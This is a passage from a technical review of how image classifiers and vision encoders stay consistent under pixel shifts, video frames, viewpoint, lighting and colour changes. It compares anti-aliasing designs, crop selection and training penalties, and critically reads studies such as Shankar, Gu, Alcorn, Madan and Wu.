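The 99.98% is due to ten of the 50,000 ImageNet pictures, in which two grids tied for the largest total.

The upside-down pictures test the distinction that Azulay and Weiss drew between full and partial invariance. Blurring and training on shifted pictures both produced consistency that depended largely on familiar content. Adaptive sampling, which is 100% consistent even before training, remained so on the upside-down pictures but classified only 45% of them correctly.

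When images are shifted by cropping, adaptive sampling loses its advantage over blurring unless the network combines the two. New pixels at the edge slightly change the first feature map, and each layer spreads that change further inward. Chaman and Dokmanić also report better accuracy with adaptive sampling, 67.1% against 64.9% on ImageNet, but those networks were trained without shifted images. On CIFAR-10, the gain mostly disappeared when the training data included shifts.

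### Keeping aliasing out of every layer

Adaptive sampling offers no guarantee for a shift of half a pixel, because the new pixel values lie on none of the original grids. Handling such shifts requires treating the network's feature maps as samples of a smooth, continuous signal, and every layer has to act on the samples as if it were acting on that signal.

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry built convolutional networks on this principle in 2023. *Alias-Free ViT* describes these networks as filtering out high frequencies before subsampling and adding steps around each non-linear function. The network interpolates the map onto a finer grid, applies the function, then filters the result and returns it to the original grid. It needs the finer grid to represent the new high frequencies that the function creates. No grid is fine enough for a ReLU, because its sharp corner creates frequencies without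 limit, but a polynomial of degree 2 at most doubles the highest frequency. Michaeli and colleagues therefore replaced the usual functions with polynomials, which makes the guarantee exact for cyclic shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel.

Chaman and Dokmanić had already noticed that polynomials are special. In the earlier example of an ideal blur, a threshold could distinguish the single 1 from the long series of smaller values, but the squares add up to 1 in both cases. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that such sums are equal for every whole-number power, but the cubes add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. For powers above 2, their theorem holds only if the map is smoother than the sampling theorem requires.

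### Patches and attention

Vision transformers have a coarser grid. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. When the picture moves by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so all the tokens change at once. The patches line up again only if the picture moves by a multiple of 16 pixels in both directions, which is true of one translation in 256. Even then, the tokens don't simply move with the picture, because a standard transformer adds a code for absolute position to each one.

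The tokens then pass through attention layers, which mix information between patches. Let each row of a table be a patch and each column a channel. Three learned matrices turn this table into queries Q, keys K and values V, and standard attention computes

softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of channels in a query. The product Q Kᵀ compares every patch with every other, and the softmax is a non-linear step applied to those comparisons. *Alias-Free ViT* considers a different form, in which f can be any function:

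Q f(Kᵀ V)

Here the product Kᵀ V compares channels. Its entry for channels a and b is the sum of Kₐ(n) × V_b(n) over all positions n. If the picture moves cyclically by a whole number of patches, both columns move together, and the sum has the same terms in a different order. A smaller shift alters the terms themselves, but Parseval's theorem shows that the sum is still the same. According to this theorem, a sum over positions equals an integral over frequencies:

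Σₙ Kₐ(n) V_b(n) = (1/2π) ∫ K̂ₐ(ω) V̂_b(ω)* dω

The hats mark Fourier transforms, which express the columns as combinations of waves, and the star marks the complex conjugate. A shift by τ multiplies both transforms by exp(jωτ), where j is the imaginary unit. The conjugate turns the second factor into exp(−jωτ), so the two cancel. The shift therefore doesn't change the product Kᵀ V or anything computed from it. Q moves with the picture, so the layer's output does too.

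The network in *Alias-Free ViT* is a modified XCiT without position codes. XCiT is an existing transformer that multiplies keys by queries in this way, so the same cancellation applies. A short series of convolutions with small strides produces the tokens, with a filter before each subsampling step, because filtering the image strongly enough for a single stride of 16 would have removed most of its detail. Polynomial activations reduced the accuracy of the smallest version from 70.4% to 65.8%, so the final design uses a smooth variant of the ReLU, with the extra steps around it, and lacks the exact guarantee.

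The next table compares three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet under cyclic shifts. The worst case covers all shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Label kept, whole-pixel shift | Label kept, half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
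| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version gains stability with almost no loss of accuracy, but it takes seven times as long to train, mainly because the Fourier transforms run slowly on current graphics processors.

*Alias-Free ViT* also tested two kinds of realistic shift: crops moved by up to six pixels, and movements of up to one pixel in steps of a sixth of a pixel. The alias-free version had the best worst-case accuracy in both tests, ahead of the other two versions and three other transformers. An ordinary vision transformer lost the most accuracy under the moving crops, but under the sub-pixel movements it unexpectedly did better than standard XCiT and the two other designs that borrow ideas from convolutional networks.

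### When new scenery enters the picture

Researchers like cyclic shifts because no part of the picture is lost, so any change in the output must come from the network. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* tests equivalent shifts by tiling copies of a picture and moving a window across them. Replacing the final dense layers of VGG16 with global averages reduced the average relative loss under such shifts from 0.09 to 0.05.

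Real cameras do not produce cyclic shifts, however, so Shifman and Weiss measured what happens under realistic ones. They resized 1000 ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out squares of 224 by 224, using only photographs whose main object lies inside every possible square. Moving the square by one pixel horizontally or vertically removes one column or row of pixels and adds another, while a diagonal move does this to both a column and a row.

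They recorded whether the label and the nearest neighbour (the picture with the most similar representation) stayed the same. The table gives the results for a random one-pixel shift and for the worst case, where the label or neighbour counts as unchanged only if it stayed the same under every one-pixel shift.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, random | Label, worst | Nearest neighbour, random | Nearest neighbour, worst |
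|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

ConvNeXt-L is a large, modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet. OpenCLIP learned from two billion images paired with text.

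Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel translation can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in state-of-the-art models. This figure counts images whose nearest neighbour changed under at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts (37.6% with DINOv2 and 43.0% with OpenCLIP). A random shift changed the nearest neighbour much less often.

A representation can still capture what a picture looks like when its nearest neighbour changes. In one printed example, a baby with a lens cap, the nearest neighbour alternates between four pictures as the square moves, but these resemble the original much more than random lens caps do. Still, with the same candidate pictures, the alias-free network's nearest neighbour changed far less often.

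The label changes are concentrated in a minority of photographs. If each of the eight possible one-pixel shifts had an independent 2.4% chance of changing DINOv2's label, at least one shift would change the label for about 18% of photographs. The actual share is 6.5%. This fits Azulay and Weiss's earlier finding that networks are very stable on typical pictures and much less so on unusual ones.

### Whether more data is enough

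In 2022 Suriya Gunasekar suggested that training on extremely large datasets might make networks robust without special architectures. With a standard vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, 37% of Shifman and Weiss's photographs kept the same nearest neighbour under every one-pixel shift, compared with 62% with DINOv2, which was trained on more data. This gives the suggestion some support, but the two models also differ in their training method.

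The other comparisons suggest that scale alone is not enough to fix the instability. ConvNeXt-L was trained on far fewer images than DINOv2 but was slightly more stable on all four measures. OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than those of the much older ResNet-50, though OpenCLIP's lower accuracy, which Shifman and Weiss measured in a different way, may be part of the reason. The alias-free network, which is based on the small ConvNeXt-T, was more stable than all of these models. More data can help a transformer make up for what its architecture lacks, but in these tests removing the aliasing improved stability more.

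DINOv2 and OpenCLIP date from 2023 or earlier, so newer encoders, and chatbots that take images as input, may behave differently. OpenCLIP is a vision-language model, but the test used only its image representations.

### Choosing the crop before the network sees it

Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, leaves the network unchanged. It scores every possible crop of a picture and gives the network only the crop with the highest score. If the picture shifts by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest. When it does, the network receives exactly the same pixels and must give the same answer.

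The score doesn't have to locate the object. One version of it multiplies the crop's pixels by fixed random numbers, adds the results and keeps the remainder after a division. The other uses a filter that responds to large bright or dark regions.

For a picture n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the probability that no shift changes the answer is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

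The proof works by counting. A shift can change the winning crop only if that crop lies near the edge, where the shift could push it out, or if a newly available crop beats it. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the bound is (83/87)², or 91%. The calculation assumes that the winner is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, which is plausible for the random score but not for the filter, because the filter favours particular kinds of content.

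With the filter, DINOv2 kept the same label under every one-pixel shift for 98.8% of photographs and the same nearest neighbour for 95.1%. Its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. In Shifman and Weiss's own table, ConvNeXt-L lost 4.5 points with the filter and ConvNeXt-T lost 5.4, although they call the loss negligible for any classifier. A crop 140 pixels wide contains only 39% of the picture, which evidently reduces DINOv2's accuracy less than that of the other two.

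For cyclic shifts, the method can use crops that wrap around the edges, which raises the guarantee to 100% with almost no loss of accuracy. For realistic shifts, the guarantee falls from 91% at one pixel to 62% at five and 42% at nine. It also covers only whole-pixel shifts, since moving a picture by half a pixel changes the contents of every crop.

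## Neighbouring video frames, viewpoint and lighting

Many things change at once between neighbouring video frames. The camera moves, an otter turns its head, a shadow passes over it, and video compression leaves slightly different traces. Engineers can design a network to ignore whole-pixel shifts because they have an exact formula for how a shift changes the pixels. They have no such formula for an otter turning its head, so they have to measure how the network responds.

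### Frames a fifteenth of a second apart

Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 video segments, each 15 to 20 seconds long. They picked single frames, called anchors, from 56,209 shots and trained their 12 architectures only on these. To test a network, they added the five frames before and the five after each anchor, at 15 frames per second, so the most distant neighbours were a third of a second away. Training on video frames mattered because networks trained only on ImageNet photographs lost an average of 27% in accuracy on this task.

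A network that classified one frame correctly was more likely to classify another correctly if the two were closer in time. More accurate networks were also more stable. Networks that started from ImageNet weights classified 83.9% to 88.7% of the anchors correctly, against 72.5% to 80.4% for those trained from scratch. Shankar and colleagues reported a small drop of about 3% for the best networks on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

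Gu and colleagues also applied ten artificial changes to the anchors to see which could replace video in a test. Across the 24 networks, stability on video correlated at 0.97 with stability under small shifts and at 0.96 with stability under changes of saturation. The correlation was only 0.4 for JPEG compression and −0.1 for pixelation. General accuracy probably explains part of the high correlations, since more accurate networks tend to do better on shifts, colours and video.

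In the study, only 1.6% of neighbouring frames were within 16 brightness steps per pixel of their anchor frame, the usual limit for adversarial changes. Of the pairs where a network was right on the anchor and wrong on its neighbour, fewer than 0.01% were within this limit. Guaranteed robustness to all changes of up to 16 steps would therefore have prevented almost none of these errors.

A larger limit would not help, because one wide enough for the average pair of frames would also allow a photograph of a dog to be changed into a picture of almost anything. Most pairs far beyond the limit of 16 also caused no error. Pixel distance is still somewhat informative, since fewer errors fell within the limit than the 1.6% expected if errors were equally common at all distances. Frames that were nearly identical in every pixel almost never caused errors, but such frames are rare in real footage.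 For other frames, the largest change in any one pixel is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Averaging the change over the whole picture might work better, though a camera moving past a striped sofa would still count as a bigger change than an otter turning its head.

### The worst of twenty frames

Shankar and colleagues took one anchor frame from each of 3,139 videos, 1,109 from the ImageNet-Vid dataset and 2,030 from the YouTube collection. Each anchor's neighbours were the ten frames before it and the ten after, all within about 0.3 seconds. After people removed the dissimilar frames, a typical anchor still had 20 neighbours, and the network had to classify all of them correctly.

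| Network | ImageNet-Vid, anchor | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | YouTube, anchor | YouTube, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, then trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, then trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |

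Shankar and colleagues report a median drop of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on YouTube across all their networks. In their full list of results, however, the YouTube median is closer to 15, and the only networks with drops near 10 are the adversarially trained one and those with extra training on YouTube frames. The first ResNet-50 in the table drops 15 points on ImageNet-Vid, which means that at least 22% of its correctly classified anchors had a wrongly classified neighbour less than a third of a second away.

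The adversarially trained network had a slightly smaller drop than the ordinary ResNet-50 but was less accurate on both datasets, which fits what Gu and colleagues found about pixel distance. Video compression doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop. Leaving out the frames that a video file stores as changes from earlier frames reduced the ResNet-152's drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but it also left only 415 anchors and fewer neighbours that the network could misclassify. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures brought no substantial improvement.

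### Why one study found 3% and the other 15 points

The results differ mainly because Gu and colleagues report average accuracy, while Shankar and colleagues report worst-case accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 100 anchors correctly, each with 20 neighbours, and gets 60 of the 2000 neighbours wrong. Its average accuracy on neighbours is 97% however the errors are distributed. Its worst-case accuracy is also 97% if all 60 errors fall in three clips, but 40% if they fall in 60 different clips. The average is the better estimate of how often a network misclassifies a single nearby frame, while the worst-case figure is more useful for a system that acts on every frame it receives, such as a car.

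Human review cannot explain the gap, although Shankar and colleagues point out that Gu and colleagues did not use it. Unreviewed frames include pairs that look different, which should make a network seem less stable. For the ResNet-152, review reduced the drop by less than two points on either dataset. The review is still useful because it shows that most of the errors occur on frames that people consider similar.

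Training accounts for some of the difference. Gu and colleagues trained all their networks on frames from the same collection as the test frames. When Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way, the drop on YouTube shrank from 13.2 points to 9.4, but on ImageNet-Vid it stayed at about 15, even though the network became much more accurate. In the studies, better networks are right on more neighbouring frames. But in Shankar and colleagues' results, accuracy on the worst frame rises roughly in line with accuracy on the anchor, so most of the gap between them remains.

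### Sequences in which only one thing changes

Many things change at once between video frames, so film doesn't show which change caused an error. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) therefore made artificial sequences from ImageNet's validation photographs. The dataset, ImageNet-P, has ten kinds of sequence, each more than 30 frames long. In eight of them, every frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before: the picture slides sideways by one pixel, rotates, changes size, tilts, changes brightness, or gains snow, motion blur or zoom blur. In the other two, each frame is the original photograph with new faint noise added.

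The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top-1 prediction changes. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, each frame is compared with the clean photograph instead. Some changes are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's result:

flip rate = flip probability of the network / flip probability of AlexNet

When a picture grew or shrank slightly over 30 steps, a ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6%, which amounts to almost five changes of label. Averaged over all ten kinds of sequence, a ResNet-50 had a flip rate of 58.0%, and the larger ResNeXt-101 had one of 43.2%. Like consistency, both measures are calculated without using the correct label. Stability was less closely linked to accuracy than on video, and VGG networks were sometimes at least as stable as the more accurate ResNets.

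Artificial sequences and real footage can also give different results for the same remedy. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to a picture and its adversarially altered copy. On a version of ImageNet-P with small pictures, it reduced a ResNet-50's flips by 41%. Gu and colleagues tried it on video, where it improved one small network by 0.8% and did not help all architectures. The pictures and training differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a remedy that works on artificial sequences will also work on real footage.

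*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports significant gains over earlier ImageNet-P scores. Its method trains a network on labels that an earlier network gave to unlabelled pictures, and adds noise during training.

### Turning the object itself

A three-dimensional model of a bus can be turned to show its far side, whereas tilting a photograph only changes the perspective. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 such models and kept the 30 most realistic: 20 vehicles and 10 street objects such as traffic lights, each from a different ImageNet class. Inception-v3, a common ImageNet network, recognised 83% of pictures showing these objects from ordinary angles.

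Alcorn and colleagues then placed each object at random positions, distances and angles against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 correctly classified only 3.09% of poses. Changing the lighting made little difference.

That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the random poses include objects so far away that they are tiny and others too close to fit in the frame. Alcorn and colleagues also describe naming an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task. Their sensitivity test is more relevant to gradual change. For each object, they chose 100 poses that the network had classified correctly, then changed one aspect of the pose at a time, trying 100 random values for each. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

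| What changes | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

The values are medians over poses and objects. Each test used only 100 random values, so the search could easily miss a smaller change that would have caused an error.

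Poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled other networks. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet's figure is almost no evidence of a shared weakness, because the pretrained AlexNet already misclassified more than 99% of random poses. YOLOv3, a network for finding objects in scenes, provides better evidence because it misclassified 75.5% of the poses despite having learned from a different dataset.

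Adding unusual poses of 30 objects to AlexNet's training data helped it recognise those objects, but helped little with others from the same classes. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.7% to 6.7% for the training objects, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% for seven other objects from the same classes. With so few training objects, though, the experiment was unlikely to show whether training on a wide variety of objects from each class would have helped more.

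### Errors between familiar views

These results have two possible explanations. People usually photograph buses from the front and side, so networks may fail on other views because they are rare in the training data. Or networks may fail even on slight changes to views that are common in the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled out the first explanation by controlling the training data.

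Madan and colleagues rendered about half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories, with 40 three-dimensional models per category and 1000 pictures of each model. Ten numbers described the camera's position, the point it faced, its rotation and the width of its view. Each scene had one to four lights, each described by 11 numbers. They sampled all these numbers uniformly from fixed ranges, so no viewpoint was rare. They also gave every object the same surface material and every scene the same background, so the network could identify objects only by their shape.

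After training the network, they started from a picture it classified correctly and searched for a similar one that it misclassified. The search tried small changes to the camera or the lights and built on those that brought the network closer to a mistake. It added no noise to the picture and stayed within the ranges used in training, so every error it found was a picture that could have been in the training set.

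| Network | Accuracy on new objects | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 70% | 58% | 36% |
| Network with blurring | 74% | 45% | 40% |
| Network with adaptive sampling | 72% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 59% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 64% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 65% | 86% | 55% |

The average change that caused an error in the first ResNet-18 was 1.83% of the full range for camera position and 6.52% for lighting. The two networks that use the remedies for shifts described earlier, Zhang's blur and Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling, were less vulnerable than the ordinary ResNet-18, but a slight camera movement still caused an error for about half the pictures. Adaptive sampling guarantees the same label under cyclic shifts, but a moving camera changes the object's outline and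 hides some of its parts.

The three transformers (ViT and the two versions of DeiT) did worst. They were also the least accurate, and the more accurate networks in the table tend to be harder to fool, as was also true on video. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each network learned from this dataset more than a weakness of transformers. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) found that the performance of convolutional networks and transformers declined about equally when the shape, pose, texture, surroundings or weather differed from the training pictures.

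Madan and colleagues also mapped where errors occurred, and found no region of camera positions or rotations that was especially difficult. Errors were scattered between correct answers, even though the training data had no gaps in viewpoint. People do find some views especially difficult, such as upside-down objects. Alcorn and colleagues had found correct answers concentrated around certain angles. The difference between the two results suggests that uneven training photographs cause that concentration.

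Madan and colleagues propose that this happens because, in data with many dimensions, most examples lie close to the true border between classes, so a network that misplaces the border only slightly makes errors near almost every example. They support this with a toy problem in which each example is a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 in one class and all between 20 and 40 in the other. Networks were more than 99% accurate on new examples, yet with moderate amounts of training data the search found an error near practically every one. The networks needed almost 100 times as much data to become robust when each example had 100 numbers instead of 20. With 500 numbers, 10 million examples were not enough.

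In the toy problem, the errors lay in a continuous zone along the border, as the theory predicts. Madan and colleagues could not check this for pictures of objects, because nobody can draw the true border for those. A network that misclassifies 30% of new pictures will also have many errors close to its correct answers wherever the true border lies, which is a plainer explanation for much of the result. They found similar errors near ImageNet photographs, both for a ResNet-18 and for OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text. For these photographs, a second network estimated how the scene would look from a slightly different position, so the altered pictures may not resemble the training data.

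### Newer encoders and vision-language models

Networks have narrowed the gap with people in recognising objects in unusual poses, and one family of models had nearly closed it by 2024. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without a background, and offered two possible names for each picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

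People and models all recognised upright objects easily. On rotated objects, people were right 98.9% of the time, while SWAG, the best of five networks trained for image recognition, reached 70.1%. Among vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7%. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 and 3.5 were considerably less accurate on rotated objects than on upright ones, as was SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. Gemini's result shows that a model can solve this task, but Google has not described its training in enough detail to explain why it succeeded.

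Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated pictures because those pictures had fooled another network, EfficientNet-L2, which put the networks at a disadvantage. On the other half, the gap was smaller but remained, with SWAG scoring 82% and people almost 100%. EfficientNet-L2, trained with the Noisy Student method, failed on only 14.5% of random rotations. Inception-v3 did far worse in Alcorn and colleagues' test, failing on 97% of poses, though that test also varied distance and position.

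People needed time to recognise rotated objects. When Ollikka and colleagues showed the picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, people's accuracy fell towards that of the networks, although people and networks still made different mistakes. Perhaps people mentally turn the object or check its parts one by one, which an ordinary classifier doesn't do in its single pass from pixels to label.

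Several newer tests examine what information encoders, the networks that turn images into representations, preserve when the viewpoint changes. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested nine encoders and distinguished uncommon views from accidental ones, such as a painting seen edge-on. Accidental views hide an object's structure, so a change in its representation is partly justified. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) had encoders label the regions of a scene from increasingly different angles. DINOv3, its predecessors and CLIP were the most robust, while the performance of SigLIP2 and TIPS declined substantially at extreme angles. DINOv3 usually performed best, but at extreme angles it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands.

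Vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 still have trouble with viewpoint, at least in tasks that require more than naming an object. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports weaknesses when an object's position, size, orientation or surroundings change. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models judged from pictures how far a task had progressed, and most did substantially worse when the example and the test picture came from different viewpoints. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5 only modestly when the viewpoints differed, and often made it less accurate when they were the same. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested whether models could tell how a camera had moved between two pictures. The best model did worse than SIFT, a much older method that matches small details between pictures. People did better as the angle grew, whereas the models often fell below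 chance.

There is less evidence of progress on video. Nobody seems to have repeated Shankar and colleagues' test on encoders from 2025 or 2026. Flicker between frames is still enough of a problem that *Instant Video Models* (2025) proposes small add-on modules to steady the output of existing image networks.

A model can also be stable between frames without detecting what changed. *What's the Catch?* (2026) tested vision-language models on short sequences in which either two consecutive frames were swapped or noise replaced one frame. The models consistently detected the noise, but in the main test they were generally near chance at detecting the swap. A model that gives every frame the same correct label would pass Shankar and colleagues' test, but could still be unable to tell which frame came first.

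## Changes of colour and attributes that leave the class alone

Brightening a photograph of an otter changes nearly every pixel but leaves the animal's outline, pose and surroundings the same. Wu and colleagues studied how networks react to such changes, then tried to train networks not to react to them. Other researchers have used image generators to edit single attributes, such as the colour of a car. Generators make far more kinds of change possible, but they add a second network that can make mistakes.

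### A recoloured copy farther away than another photograph

Wu and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet's validation set and changed the brightness, contrast, saturation (how intense the colours are) or hue (where they lie on the colour circle). They fed each original x and its copy x′ to a ResNet-50 and calculated the squared distance between the two lists of logits. Then they looked for another photograph v of the same class that was closer to the original than the copy was:

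‖ z(x′) − z(x) ‖² > ‖ z(v) − z(x) ‖²

Wu and colleagues report that such photographs are easy to find. They also used three standard methods to plot one randomly chosen photograph, its four altered copies and the rest of its class as points on flat maps. The altered copies were not the original's nearest neighbours on any of the maps. They conclude that semantic discontinuity is common even without adversarial changes.

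The pairs show that an altered copy can lie farther from its original than another photograph of the same class does, but not how often this happens. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so each original has 49 others that could happen to lie close to it. A count over many originals would have been more informative, for example the share of copies that lie farther from their original than the typical photograph of the class does. The maps cover only one photograph, and reducing 1000 logits to two dimensions can separate points that are close together in the full space.

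The distance between two images' logits also need not reflect how similar the images are in meaning. Training pushes a classifier to treat all otters alike. If it gave every unaltered otter photo the same logits, any change in the logits caused by brightening one photo would put the brightened copy farther from its original than every other otter photo. Suppose the logits for otter, beaver and mink are 12, 3 and 0 for the original, 8, 2 and 0 for a brighter copy, and 11, 4 and 1 for another otter. The squared distance from the original is 17 for the copy and 3 for the other otter, but all three images get a probability above 0.99 for "otter".

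### Penalising the distance

Because ordinary training never compares a picture with its own altered copy, Wu and colleagues added a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = ordinary loss + α × ‖ z(x′) − z(x) ‖²

The copy x′ can be a recoloured picture or an adversarial one. The weight α was 1 in the main experiments. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, raising α made the logits much steadier but slightly lowered accuracy.

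Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty flattens the network. For a small change Δx, the logits change by roughly J Δx, where J is a table of slopes, one for each logit and pixel. Keeping this product small should limit the influence of any single pixel. However, the product can be small even if J is steep in directions that the training changes never take. The approximation also fails for large changes, including some in their colour test.

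The test applied each change at four evenly spaced levels. Brightness rose in steps of 16 to a maximum of 64, and the hue shift rose in steps of 0.1 to a maximum of 0.4. Contrast and saturation were multiplied by 1.25 at the weakest level and by 2 at the strongest. On the usual scales, a brightness change of 64 is a quarter of the full range, and a hue shift of 0.4 is 144° on the colour circle. That shift is enough to turn red into green, which might change the class of some fruit.

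Networks trained with the penalty had smaller logit distances under all four colour changes. The penalty directly rewards smaller distances, and a network can reduce them partly by shrinking its logits. Halving every logit divides all squared distances by four without changing any label. Repeating the search for closer photographs would have been a better test, because shrinking all logits equally leaves the order of the distances unchanged.

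The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet, then tested them on images with adversarial changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.99% | 9.34% | 73.42% | 0.49% |
| Ordinary with penalty | 67.01% | 16.01% | 72.01% | 0.94% |
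| Adversarial | 63.80% | 44.30% | 55.43% | 8.25% |
| Adversarial with penalty | 59.62% | 54.04% | 50.66% | 32.55% |

The penalty hardly improved accuracy under attack on ImageNet when used without adversarial training. When the two were combined, accuracy under attack rose by 24 points and accuracy on clean images fell by almost 5. Wu and colleagues note that this combination is equivalent to adversarial logit pairing, the method that made labels more stable on artificial sequences but hardly helped on video.

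The 24 points may overstate the benefit of the penalty, because the baseline was weak. The baseline, an adversarially trained ImageNet network, was trained on changes of up to 16 steps but withstood changes of up to 8 steps only 8.25% of the time. The attack also searched for only ten rounds. A longer search can only find more errors, so 32.55% is an upper limit on accuracy under attack.

### Scrambled pictures and other benefits

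Wu and colleagues also claim that the penalty makes networks rely more on meaning. To test this, they damaged the meaning of pictures in three ways and measured how much accuracy remained.

In the first test, Wu and colleagues slid the picture's red channel diagonally by between 1/32 and 1/4 of its side length and the green channel by half as much, with pixels re-entering at the opposite edge. In the second, they scrambled the pixels in the central area, which they found contains the relevant object in over 95% of ImageNet's validation pictures. In the third, they cut the picture into blocks and shuffled them. Networks trained with the penalty lost more accuracy in all three tests. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks depend less on texture, background and other cues that the changes leave intact.

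A lower score on damaged pictures can have other causes. A network that guessed at random would do best by this standard, and the adversarially trained network with the penalty was more than 20 points behind the ordinary one even on intact ImageNet pictures. The comparison between ordinary training with and without the penalty is fairer, because their clean accuracy was similar. But the damage also adds coloured fringes and hard edges that no training picture contains, and the penalised network may be less robust to those. A shift of 1/32 is only 7 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide picture, and people would probably still recognise the object, so a loss of accuracy there looks more like a fault than a strength. Testing an equally strong disturbance that left the meaning intact would have helped to separate these explanations.

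The remaining experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the printed examples, saliency maps for the penalised networks look more concentrated on the object. When Wu and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-100 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.61% for the ordinary network, 84.78% with the penalty and 86.40% with the penalty and adversarial training. On two sets of digits, the gains were below one point.

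In a test of bias, 95% of training digits had a red background and 5% a blue one, and the proportions were reversed for testing. The penalty raised accuracy from 96.01% to 97.54%. But the background colour doesn't indicate which digit is shown, so the test measures tolerance of a rarer colour more than bias. Training on recoloured pictures without the penalty might have brought the same gain, and none of the four types of training separates the effect of the pictures from that of the penalty.

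### Changing attributes from inside a generator

A formula can brighten a whole picture, but an image generator can make changes that a formula can't, such as making a volcano flatter or a dog's coat curlier. The kind used most in these experiments, a generative adversarial network, turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture through a chain of layers. A small change to the code produces a slightly different picture, in which the object may have moved, turned or changed shape.

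Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, made changes between the layers as well as in the code. If gᵢ is layer i and aᵢ its output, the altered generator computes

aᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ × σᵢ

where pᵢ is the change and σᵢ scales it to each value's normal variation. Early layers control coarse features, such as the shape of a building, and late layers control fine ones, such as the texture of a brick.

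For each generated picture, Dunn and colleagues picked a wrong label at random and searched for a small change that made the classifier choose it. They gradually relaxed a limit on the size of the change until the search succeeded. In one example, the classifier labelled a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted and a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground. Five people then voted on whether the changed picture still showed the original class.

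The table gives the average size of the change required. Larger numbers mean a more robust classifier, but sizes can be compared only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, Noisy Student | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
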